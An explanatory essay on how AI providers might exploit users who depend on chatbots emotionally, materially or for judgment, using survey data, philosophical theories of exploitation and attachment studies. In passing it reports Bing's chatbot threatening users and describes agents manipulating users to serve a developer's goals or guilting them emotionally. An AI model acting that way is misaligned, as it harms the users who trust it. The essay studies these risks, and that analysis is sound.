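# Preventing exploitative relationships between AI agents and the people who depend on them

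## Who is involved when a person depends on an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that talks with a person, or carries out tasks for them, over days, months or years. Americans use OpenAI's ChatGPT the most, and other agents include Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. People ask these systems to find facts and draft letters. Many also ask whether to see a doctor about a rash or how to answer an angry sister, and some come to treat the system as a friend. The *provider* is the company that builds or runs the agent and can change how it behaves.

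This kind of reliance is often harmless and often useful. It also gives the provider an opportunity to exploit the person (take unfair advantage of them), because someone who would find it hard to stop using a product has little bargaining power.

### The parties

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the relationship between a user and an AI agent includes the provider as a third party, because the provider chose, maintains and may revise every feature of the system that the user relates to. Often, advertisers who pay to reach the user and sellers whose goods the agent recommends or buys are also involved.

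The provider may be more than one company, as when one firm trains a model and another pays for access to it and builds a product on top. Lange argues that responsibility follows control, so whoever sets the training objectives is responsible for them, and whoever decides on updates is responsible for those. Lange leaves open the case of someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, which differs because nobody else can revise that copy.

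Some agents are companion chatbots, meaning that a provider offers them, or a person uses them, as a friend, partner or confidant. Luka's Replika is a well-known example. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion to anyone who confides in it every night.

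### How many people use AI for company or advice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, 1 in 5 say they get emotional support or advice from chatbots, twice the share of all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

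*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a far higher figure, counting 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". To qualify, a person had to have used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one purpose on a list. The list includes amusing oneself, which two thirds of the group had done. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. As shares of all adult internet users, about 10% had sought personal advice and about 5% had turned to AI when lonely. These results are close to Pew's, so the two surveys differ mainly in whom they call a companion user, and much less in what they found people do.

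Within the Elon group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Most of this happens on general-purpose products. 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The group was small, though. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points.

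Using chatbots for health advice is more common than using them for company or comfort. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June 2026 that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Some figures from other countries are higher, at least among young people. In South Korea, a recruitment service surveyed 1,110 Generation Z job seekers and found that 70% had confided a worry or private feelings to generative AI, and that 76% of those had acted on its advice (김, 2026, *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*). Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named a friend, 26% named AI and 18% named family.

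Most of these users report that it helps. Among Americans who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. In the Elon group, 77% often or sometimes feel better after an exchange, and 16% feel worse. These figures are self-reported, mostly by people who have kept using the product, so they probably overstate its benefits a little. Even so, they make it hard to describe dependence on AI as simply harmful.

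### What the provider controls

The provider trains the model, choosing the texts and human feedback that shape its habits, such as how readily it contradicts a user. It also gives the model a persona, which includes a name, a tone, a degree of warmth and a list of subjects to refuse. The provider decides what the system stores between conversations and can use in later ones, sets prices, and chooses which features cost extra. Lange adds two less visible settings, the threshold at which the system steps in when a conversation looks dangerous and the parameters that affect *engagement*, meaning how much and how often people use the product.

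All of this can change after the user has signed up. The standard example dates from February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Apparently in response, Luka removed Replika's capacity for erotic conversation. DiPaola and Calo recount in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that companions that had flirted with their users the day before now turned them down, although erotic conversation had been a feature of the paid version. Some users had formed romantic attachments, and the reaction was severe enough that the company posted suicide prevention information.

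In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report, Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) describe the imbalance in terms from the philosopher Seth Lazar. One party has power over another when it can make decisions that affect the other's interests without facing comparably bad consequences. Luka could alter a relationship that mattered a great deal to a customer, and no single customer could do anything similar to Luka. In a friendship, disappointment or anger can make the other person stop and reconsider, but reproaching the agent doesn't help because it has no feelings to appeal to.

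This power has limits. Luka later restored erotic roleplay for the customers who had come to rely on it, which suggests that collective protest had some effect. Users can also leave, and almost half of the Elon group regularly used two or more chatbots, so many of them already had an alternative. How much the option to leave protects a person depends on what they would lose by leaving.

### How the provider earns money

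Providers draw on several kinds of income, and each rewards something different.

- **Subscriptions.** The user pays a fixed sum per month or year. The provider gains when the user renews, while an extra hour of conversation only adds to its computing bill.
- **In-app purchases.** The user pays for additions one at a time. DiPaola and Calo describe Replika's system as it stood in 2023: users earned or bought "gems" and "coins" and spent them on clothes, interests and personality traits for their companion. A subscription of $60 a year added voice calls and selfies.
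- **Advertising.** Companies pay to appear beside or within the conversation, so the provider gains from more visits and from conversations that touch on things to buy.
- **Commissions.** A seller pays the provider a share of a sale that the agent brings about. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, lists e-commerce beside subscriptions, advertising and metered access in OpenAI's revenue strategy.

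Providers also sell businesses whole products or metered access to the model, and that income depends much less on any one person's attachment. By contrast, DiPaola and Calo point out that Replika's customers pay for different levels of interpersonal interaction, so the company depends financially on emotional connection and long use.

OpenAI is an example of the mix at a large provider. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay, according to a Bloomberg report carried in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). Roughly eleven users in twelve therefore pay nothing. OpenAI has also sold advertising since February 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counts more than 100,000 advertisers and 83 countries. OpenAI's finance chief told an industry event that advertising was running at $2 billion a year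 before the holiday season and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Total revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, advertising is a small but quickly growing share of revenue, between 5% and 8%.

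Providers have a fair argument for advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents advertising as helping to keep a free version available to more than a billion people, many of whom would presumably not pay. But some of this income creates a *conflict of interest*, in which the provider makes decisions on a user's behalf and can gain from deciding against that user's interest. A paid subscription avoids the advertiser's influence, though a provider that depends on renewals still has a reason to make leaving unpleasant.

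### Three kinds of dependence

People depend on an AI agent in different ways, and what they stand to lose differs too.

*Emotional dependence* is reliance on an agent for comfort or attachment that makes it painful to stop using it. Manzini and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum, from something like a child's fondness for a toy, which raises no concern, to finding it emotionally difficult or impossible to part with the technology. One respondent in the Elon survey, for example, is very isolated because of health conditions and relies on AI to meet social needs. Even among people who use AI socially, only a minority are this strongly attached. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked these users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.

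*Material dependence* is reliance on an agent for practical needs that would be hard to meet another way. Manzini and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a visually impaired user who is offered help with getting around the city by a healthcare assistance programme. The user decides not to register because an AI agent already provides this help, and they assume it will continue to. They need not be emotionally attached to the agent to depend on it. If the provider later withdraws the agent because the market has shifted or a regulation has changed, the user has no other support in place, though the provider may not have intended this. Manzini and colleagues argue that a company whose product meets such basic needs takes on a responsibility to those users, which includes steps to limit the harm if it shuts the service down.

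*Reliance on the agent's judgment* deserves its own category, although Manzini and colleagues do not list it separately. Here the user hands over part of a decision to the agent. For example, someone with a pain in their side might stay at home because a chatbot advised waiting. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. Most people who do this are getting a second opinion. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes a cluster of severe cases in which users consulted the AI compulsively across many areas of life and depended on it for routine decisions. They dismissed other sources of help and were distressed by message limits or the loss of a conversation. Most people in these cases still had some human support, though a substantial share had very little left.

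Reliance on an agent's judgment is probably the hardest of the three for a user to notice. A lonely person usually knows they would miss the companion, and the visually impaired user knows that they rely on the agent to get across town, but someone who has taken a year of sensible-sounding advice has no obvious occasion to check how good it was.

The same person can easily depend on an agent for comfort, practical help and counsel. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*, one respondent calls AI a friend because it understands and advises them, and helps them write e-mails, fix their résumé and apply for jobs. If that agent changed, the respondent would lose all three at once.

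### What each side knows

*Information asymmetry* means that one party knows things that matter to the relationship and the other cannot find them out. The asymmetry between a provider and a user has two parts.

In the Elon group, 73% are open and honest when they chat with AI, and 39% have told it things they would not tell other people. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) suggest that people respond socially to a system that converses fluently and start to treat it as a confidant when they return to it repeatedly, so they disclose more than they would to a search box. However, a humanlike system makes some people uneasy, and they hold back. Unlike a human confidant, who forgets things and has other matters to attend to, an AI agent can store what it receives indefinitely and analyse it in bulk, and the company behind it may have access to the results.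 This matters even if nobody at the company reads the information. Register and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses personal information to turn down a mortgage application without any human involvement.

Users seem aware of the privacy risk. Only 31% of the Elon group had complete or a lot of trust that their conversations were private, and Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Many confide anyway, perhaps because the help is worth the risk to them or because they have nobody else to tell.

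The user also cannot see how the provider develops and oversees the agent. Lange lists the provider's training data, evaluation procedures, monitoring systems and process for revising the product. Without access to these, a user cannot check whether the agent is working in their interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for the user's health while also optimising for engagement. If such an assistant suggested checking in three times a day, the user could not tell from the message whether the advice was sound or was there because check-ins raise usage figures.

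Updates make matters worse because they change the agent the user has learned to rely on. A user whose agent seems warmer this month, or recommends a certain brand of running shoe more often, cannot tell whether the cause is a new model, a new persona, something the user wrote earlier or a new commercial deal. Users can adjust the settings, disclose less or leave. Lange objects that none of these steps protects them from choices the provider makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare, and users who cannot see those choices will not know when they should leave.

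## When a relationship counts as exploitative

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. People often use each other's weaknesses without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence. Plumbers, similarly, make money when other people's pipes burst. So the fact that a company makes money from lonely people doesn't by itself show that it exploits them.

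*Exploitation* (Vrousalis, 2017), a review of the philosophical literature, starts from a formula that most theories could accept: A exploits B if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. The requirement that A benefits separates exploitation from plain mistreatment. Doctors who insult medical students abuse them, but a hospital that gains from working its interns long hours for low pay may be exploiting them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users, which *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example of direct emotional harm. It probably wasn't exploitation, because nobody seems to have gained from it.

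Most of the disagreement is about what "taking advantage" means, as an invented case can show. Nora, a widow who lives alone, pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot. She talks to it most evenings and is happier for it. After a year, the provider doubles her price to $20, as it does for all subscribers, because it has noticed that people who stay that long rarely cancel. Running the service for her still costs the provider $4 a month. Rival companions cost $10, but they have no information about her. She would pay up to $60 a month to keep hers, so she grumbles and pays the $20.

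### Better off and still exploited

Some exploitation leaves the victim worse off, as coercive sex trafficking does. Such exploitation usually involves fraud or coercion and is already wrong on those grounds, so philosophers have written more about *mutually beneficial exploitation*, in which both sides gain. The standard example is a seller who meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is much better off than if the seller had walked past, but the seller still seems to have taken unfair advantage.

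The puzzle mostly disappears once we specify what the deal is being compared with. The hiker is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one. Vrousalis gives a numerical example in which two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other on a sweatshop contract, after which the owner has 100 units and the worker has 6. The worker has gained 1 unit, but an equal split would have given each of them 53.

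Nora is in a similar position. At $10 a month, she gained $50 (the $60 the companion is worth to her, minus the price) and the provider gained $6. At $20, she gains $40 and the provider gains $16. She is still much better off than she would be without the companion, but $10 a month worse off than before. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether $10 was the fair price or just a low one.

Defining a fair deal as one that splits the gains equally gives absurd results. By that standard, Nora is exploiting the provider, because she keeps $40 of the $56 they gain between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the hiker in the desert. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the joint gain even at $1,000 a bottle.

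The case assumes that Nora benefits, but whether companion chatbots benefit their users is disputed. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises the two sides. De Freitas and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companions reduce loneliness about as much as human interaction does, mainly because users feel heard. Jacobs objected in the same year that companions reproduce loneliness in a new medium and do not relieve it sustainably. If Jacobs is right about people like Nora, she may be a victim of harmful exploitation, which is easier to condemn than exploitation that benefits her.

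### What makes the advantage unfair

One old answer is that a relationship is exploitative when the price is too high. John Locke wrote in 1661 that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, because that is the going rate there. But if anchors normally sell for £100, a seller may not charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. In Alan Wertheimer's modern version, the fair price is what the good would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where no one is under undue pressure and both sides have the same information. Nora's extra $10 looks a lot like the markup on the anchor. Newcomers can get a companion for $10, and she pays double because she is attached to hers.

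The market price depends on what she is buying. A companion chatbot costs $10, but only one seller offers the companion that remembers her husband's name, so it has no market price. Wertheimer's conditions are also stricter than ordinary morality. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and universities charge students for knowing things that students don't, but neither is obviously unfair. Vrousalis makes the opposite objection, that even competitive prices can be exploitative. If women were abundant and men scarce, a perfectly competitive market might leave women raising babies for long hours while men worked very little for high salaries. The men would still seem to be exploiting the women.

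Robert Goodin's account focuses more on the relationship than the price. He defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", which violates a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. The provider therefore has the same duty to Nora whether she is lonely because her husband died or because she quarrelled with all her friends. When it raised the price because people in her position seldom leave, it was playing for advantage. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues more broadly that companion products can commodify intimacy through emotionally manipulative design, a criticism that would apply even if the provider had never raised the price.

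Accounts of this type tend to condemn too much. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that exploiting a person means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which would also cover Nora's original $10. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a desert café that sells water to thirsty walkers at about the price people pay elsewhere. The café profits from their thirst, but calling it exploitative seems mistaken. Wood can reply that exploitation is typically wrong, but not by definition. The café could then be exploitative without acting wrongly, but calling a provider exploitative would no longer settle whether it has done anything wrong.

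Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, argues that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Malmqvist and Szigeti treat this as a combination of the fairness and vulnerability theories. It explains the desert cases well, since the café's gain is moderate and the gain on the $1,000 bottle is excessive. By this standard, Nora's provider probably isn't exploiting her, because a gain of $16 on a service that costs $4 is a large margin but a small sum, and she could refuse, though she would be sad for a while. The answer would probably change if the provider charged $55 a month to a housebound user who has nobody else to talk to. The judgment therefore depends heavily on what "reasonably" means and on how much a particular user would lose by leaving.

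For Ruth Sample, exploitation is a failure of respect. A person can fail to respect someone by neglecting what they need for their wellbeing, by taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or by treating some part of them as a market good when nobody should trade it. On this account, whether the provider exploits Nora depends partly on her finances. If the extra $120 a year comes out of her heating budget, the provider profits while a basic need goes unmet. If she is comfortably off, Sample's account gives her little to complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that as a weakness, since one rich person can still cheat another over a yacht. Sample later concedes that improper commodification doesn't amount to exploitation by itself, so her point about markets isn't enough to show that selling companionship is always exploitative.

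Vrousalis argues that exploitation is the dividend A extracts from B's servitude. A dominates B by getting B to act for reasons that depend on A's power over B. Successful doctors also have power over their patients, but they help patients act for the sake of their health, a reason that doesn't depend on the doctor's power. On this view, Nora is dominated if she pays $20 because the provider holds a year of her conversations and so has power over her, even if everyone else pays $20 too. She is not dominated if she pays because the service is worth $20 to her. Vrousalis accepts that an offer can be fair and still exploitative. If the provider let her take her history to a rival, most of the domination would disappear even if the price stayed the same. Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness for gain is hard to fault unless the terms are also unfair. A hungry customer buys a sandwich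 because the seller controls the sandwiches, and nobody objects if the price is normal.

The accounts disagree further if the reason for the price increase changes. Suppose the cost of serving each user had risen by $10 and every provider had started charging $20, leaving Nora's provider with the same $6 gain as before.

| Account | Price doubles, costs unchanged | Price doubles everywhere because costs rose |
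|---|---|---|
| Unfair price (Wertheimer) | Exploitative, if rival companions count as the same good | Not exploitative |
| Abuse of vulnerability (Goodin) | Exploitative | Probably not, as the provider gains nothing extra from her loneliness |
| Excessive gain from someone who cannot reasonably refuse (Valdman) | Probably not at $20 | Not exploitative |
| Disrespect (Sample) | Exploitative if paying leaves a basic need unmet | Possibly exploitative, on the same test |
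| Domination (Vrousalis) | Exploitative if she pays because she is at the provider's mercy | Possibly exploitative, for the same reason |

Higher costs are a good excuse on the first three accounts but a weak one on the other two. The accounts also point to different remedies. A price cap would satisfy Wertheimer but do little for Vrousalis, who would care more about whether Nora can leave. Most people seem to have both concerns. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. By that everyday standard, the provider looks exploitative if it used its power over Nora to get the extra $10, and much less so if it was passing on higher costs.

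### Whether an unfair deal can be worse than no deal

Nora's provider could argue that nobody obliged it to build a companion at all. This defence relies on what philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*. If A has a right not to deal with B, and the deal benefits both, has B's consent and harms nobody else, then making the deal cannot be worse than making no deal. People don't usually blame someone for staying at home after a hurricane, so it seems odd to blame a trader who drives in with generators and sells them at inflated prices to willing buyers.

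Most exploitation theorists doubt the non-worseness claim, although they have found it hard to say exactly where it fails. One response is to accept it but conclude that the people who stayed at home are more blameworthy than everyone assumed. Nora's case allows a simpler response. The claim depends on the provider having a right not to deal with her, which is plausible the day before she subscribes but less so a year later, when she has come to rely on a product designed to be relied on. If a provider owes something to users who depend on it for basic needs, as Manzini and colleagues hold, it can't simply compare its behaviour with never having dealt with them. The desert seller and the hiker have no such history, so the claim is probably stronger in their case than for companion chatbots.

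Even if the provider is doing wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop it. Wood warns that preventing an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person worse off than the exploitation did. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, which is about sweatshops, similarly argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. If a price cap drove Nora's provider out of business, she would lose her companion. The risk depends on the market. A monopolist forbidden to charge an exorbitant price may well offer a reasonable one, but sellers in a highly competitive market can't afford to. Nora's provider was making $6 a month from her at the old price, so it would probably have carried on. Wood also points to the remedy of removing the vulnerability and leaving the deal alone, which for Nora might mean a weekly lunch club.

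*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* defends the provider on other grounds. It argues that morally valid consent overrides the unfairness of a deal, so wrongful exploitation requires defective consent. Vrousalis has a counterexample that also fits companion chatbots. Charlotte is deeply in love with Werther, who is indifferent to her. She gives away her whole livelihood to impress him, and he takes the gifts, flattered and amused, without discouraging her. Charlotte knows what she is doing and does it freely, but Werther still exploits her.

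The argument from consent holds only if Nora's consent is valid. Manzini and colleagues take three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, must decide voluntarily, and must know the relevant facts. Nora is competent and can understand her bill. But when she signed up, she may not have known that the price would double, or that the provider was counting on her being too attached to leave by then.

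### Manipulation, deception, coercion and dependence

People often use "manipulation", "coercion" and "deception" interchangeably with "exploitation", but a provider can be guilty of any one of these without the others. Manzini and colleagues contrast *rational persuasion*, which presents truthful and fair arguments, with *manipulation*, which intentionally and often covertly takes advantage of weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, for example by stirring up emotions that work against their considered judgment. *Coercion* forces someone to act by leaving them no acceptable choice. *Deception* gives them a false belief.

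In the original case the provider did none of this. It sent Nora an honest notice of the new price. If it had promised in January that the price would never go up, that would have been deception. If the companion had told her that it would be heartbroken to lose her, that would have been manipulation, and also deception, since it would not have felt heartbroken. If the provider had threatened to send her conversations to her children unless she paid, that would have been coercion. Any of these would make the case against the provider stronger and simpler, but under most of the accounts above, a relationship can be exploitative without them.

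Manipulation and coercion can also occur without exploitation. A fitness assistant that shamed its user into taking a walk would be manipulative, but it wouldn't be exploiting anyone if only the user gained. A robber who takes a purse at gunpoint coerces the victim, but Vrousalis argues that this is robbery, not exploitation. Vrousalis also separates coercion from force. Coercion requires a person who makes a threat, so the wind can force someone to do something but cannot coerce them. If Nora's loneliness left her with no acceptable alternative to paying, her circumstances would force her to pay, but nobody would have coerced her.

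Dependence describes the user's situation, not the provider's conduct. Children depend on parents and pupils on teachers, mostly to their benefit. But dependence also creates an opportunity for exploitation. Vrousalis distinguishes the features that make a person exploitable from the features that the exploiter uses. Nora's loneliness makes her exploitable, and the provider uses her capacity for affection.

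### Who does the exploiting

Exploitation requires that the exploiter benefits, and on most current theories today's AI systems have no welfare to improve. If that is right, Nora's companion is the means of exploitation and someone else is the exploiter. This holds even if the companion is demanding, as some are. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion users, participants described companions that frequently expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a user to reassure it of her love. If AI systems turned out to have interests, the answer to who is exploiting Nora might change, but she would be just as vulnerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes this point about loneliness generally, arguing that companions can exploit it however society classifies them.

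The provider clearly does gain. Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), as Lange describes it, treats alignment (making AI systems pursue the right goals) as an arrangement among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Things can go wrong between any two of them. Gabriel and Keeling call it *Type 4 misalignment* when an AI system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense, and they observe that standard framings of alignment tend to leave these cases out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of a system that manipulates a user into serving the developer's goals. The same list of misalignment types includes cases where the agent or society gains at the user's expense, so the category helps identify which party is responsible.

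Type 4 misalignment and exploitation overlap but aren't the same. An agent that damaged a user's health to improve the provider's usage figures would fit the category whether or not anyone called it exploitation. Conversely, Nora's provider might be exploiting her even if its agent behaves perfectly, for example by doubling the price of a companion that is honest, kind and good for her. Testing the companion would not reveal this problem. Lange points out that aligning an AI system's behaviour with the user's interests doesn't align the developer's own choices with what the developer owes the user.

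It is less clear what the provider has to know. Manzini and colleagues point out that users can become emotionally dependent without anyone intending it, because people see humanlike qualities in these systems largely involuntarily. Benjamin Ferguson has proposed that A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs B. Ferguson argues that almost every deal is slightly unfair to somebody, often without either side knowing to whom, and that it would be strange to call all of them exploitation. Under this condition, a start-up that doubled its prices in a panic over its computing bill might not be exploiting its users. Nora's provider had looked at its cancellation figures, so it at least ought to have known that its gain wronged her.

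Third parties can gain as well. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) objects to advertising inside companion chatbots because users expect intimacy, trust and validation there. If a mattress company paid to be mentioned whenever Nora said she was sleeping badly, it would profit from her trust in the companion. Whether the company exploits her depends on what it knew and on whether buying a place in the conversation counts as a relationship with her. The provider has less of an excuse, because it sold that place. It is harder to defend the claim that "the system" itself exploits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social arrangements can make people vulnerable without benefiting from it, so the exploiters are whoever gains within those arrangements.

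### What users can expect from an AI agent

Theories of exploitation describe one way a relationship can go wrong. *The Code That Binds Us* aims more broadly to set minimum conditions for an appropriate relationship between a person and an AI assistant. Manzini and colleagues take four values from human relationships and match each with a risk.

- **Benefit.** If the burdens of a relationship consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. The matching risk is direct emotional or physical harm, for instance from dangerous advice.
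- **Flourishing.** A relationship should leave room for people to grow into who they want to be. An agent that always agrees may stop a user from questioning their own assumptions, and may make human company seem like too much trouble.
- **Autonomy.** People should act on motives of their own. The risk is that someone exploits their emotional dependence to change what they believe or choose.
- **Care.** Caring for someone involves a commitment to meet their needs. The risk is material dependence on a provider that has made no such commitment.

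Nora's relationship benefits her, by stipulation. Whether it supports her flourishing depends on whether she has stopped going to choir. The price rise is a problem for autonomy and care, because her attachment weakened her ability to say no and the provider responded to it by charging more. A relationship can also fail on these values without anyone gaining, as when an agent accidentally flatters a user into complacency, so "inappropriate" covers more than "exploitative". Manzini and colleagues admit two limits. They draw on Western philosophy, and some users want an AI companion precisely because it isn't like a person.

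The four values are meant to apply to every kind of relationship, though their importance varies with context. Earp and colleagues' *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) starts instead from the differences between roles. It describes relationships by how far people expect them to involve *care* (help given without keeping count), *transaction* (fair exchange), *hierarchy* (one side having authority) and *mating* (sex or romance). *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) reports how a representative sample of Americans rated human relationships on these scales. They expected siblings, for example, to show strong care but only weak transaction and hierarchy. The ratings predicted other people's moral judgments better than social closeness or genetic relatedness did. Failing to meet someone's emotional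 needs seemed worse between friends, and refusing a reasonable order seemed worse from an employee.

The same behaviour can therefore be acceptable from one agent and not from another. An essay on Stuff, a technology site, gives the example of a chatbot that insists on changing the subject when its user mentions feeling depressed. This is clearly wrong for a companion but may be reasonable for a tutor. Such judgments are harder for general-purpose agents, because a student can start the evening learning to code with an agent and end it crying to the same agent about a break-up.

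Role norms also help explain why people might disagree about Nora. Sellers raise prices all the time, and by the norms of transaction the provider may owe her only notice of the new price. But friends don't bill each other, and the companion presents itself as a friend while the provider behind it acts as a seller. Reinecke and colleagues ask how the presence of that third party affects people's sense of the transaction, but they leave the question open. They also say that people's expectations are only a starting point for working out what is right, and they propose studies of human–AI relationships but don't yet have results. Still, a company that advertises its product as someone who cares has invited Nora to expect care, so it has little reason to object when she judges the price rise by that standard.

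## How dependence forms and what it costs to leave

Nora's provider could double her price because it had noticed that people who stay for a year rarely cancel. If the price had doubled in her first week, she would probably have closed the app. Since then she has told the companion about her husband, liked how it answered, got used to talking to it after dinner, and perhaps called her friends less often. Researchers have studied each of these steps, some much more thoroughly than others.

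### From first use to attachment

Disclosure usually comes early. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a study of 18 Replika users whose relationships grew partly because the chatbot seemed accepting, understanding and non-judgmental. The same researchers then followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually, though users varied a lot in how much they disclosed. Interviews like these are good for describing what attachment feels like, but they can't show what caused it, because people who felt none had probably stopped using Replika before the interviews.

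Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the process experimentally in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences or expressing interest in the user's life. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could make the model's replies warmer or colder on a scale from −1 to +1. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics while others debated government policy, and some had a version that could draw on earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation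 and answered questions a month later.

Participants felt fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version, averaging 68 on a 100-point scale. Those who discussed emotional topics were more comfortable than the policy group by 4 points in the first week and 9 points in the fourth, so confiding seems to make it easier to confide again.

The warmth of the replies also made a difference. People who had a warm model scored 10 points higher than people who had a cold one on feeling understood, and 6 points higher on feeling sad when conversations ended. They also moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, but didn't find it any more helpful. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5 and fell at the warmest setting, which people seem to have found excessive. Kirk and colleagues compared these settings with real products and placed the median model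 released in 2025 at 0.28, closer to the peak than to neutral.

Participants could easily tell whether their model remembered them, but memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found it, and no detectable effect on most other measures. One possible explanation is that warmth makes people feel known. Even when the model remembered nothing, participants rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Four weeks may also be too short for a shared history to matter much. Memory could still make an agent harder to leave later, even if it doesn't cause the initial attachment.

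Habit comes next. Psychologists distinguish *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (feeling driven to have more). A smoker, for example, may still crave cigarettes but no longer enjoy them much. In the first conversation, the warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations rose, most steeply for the warm models, and people who had used a warm model were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But much of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

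Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. Another 45% came to both like and want it more. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm model rather than policy conversations with a cold one, one additional person fitted the dependency pattern. That is a sizeable effect for ten minutes a day. But the study measured wanting by how sad people felt when a conversation ended. A person can feel a little sadder each week and enjoy the conversations a little less, yet have no trouble stopping.

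*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that points the other way. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. So talking to a companion every day doesn't reliably create a habit, at least in people who do it at a researcher's request. People who download a companion because they are lonely may well respond differently.

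### Loneliness and the displacement of other people

The last step is displacement, in which the agent takes up time the person used to spend with friends, family or professionals, or meets needs that those people used to meet. This matters for exploitation because it removes the alternatives that would make leaving easy.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, looked for displacement in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Across these conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The coefficient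 was −0.02 for both, on scales several points long. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of other things, such as the holidays or the weather.

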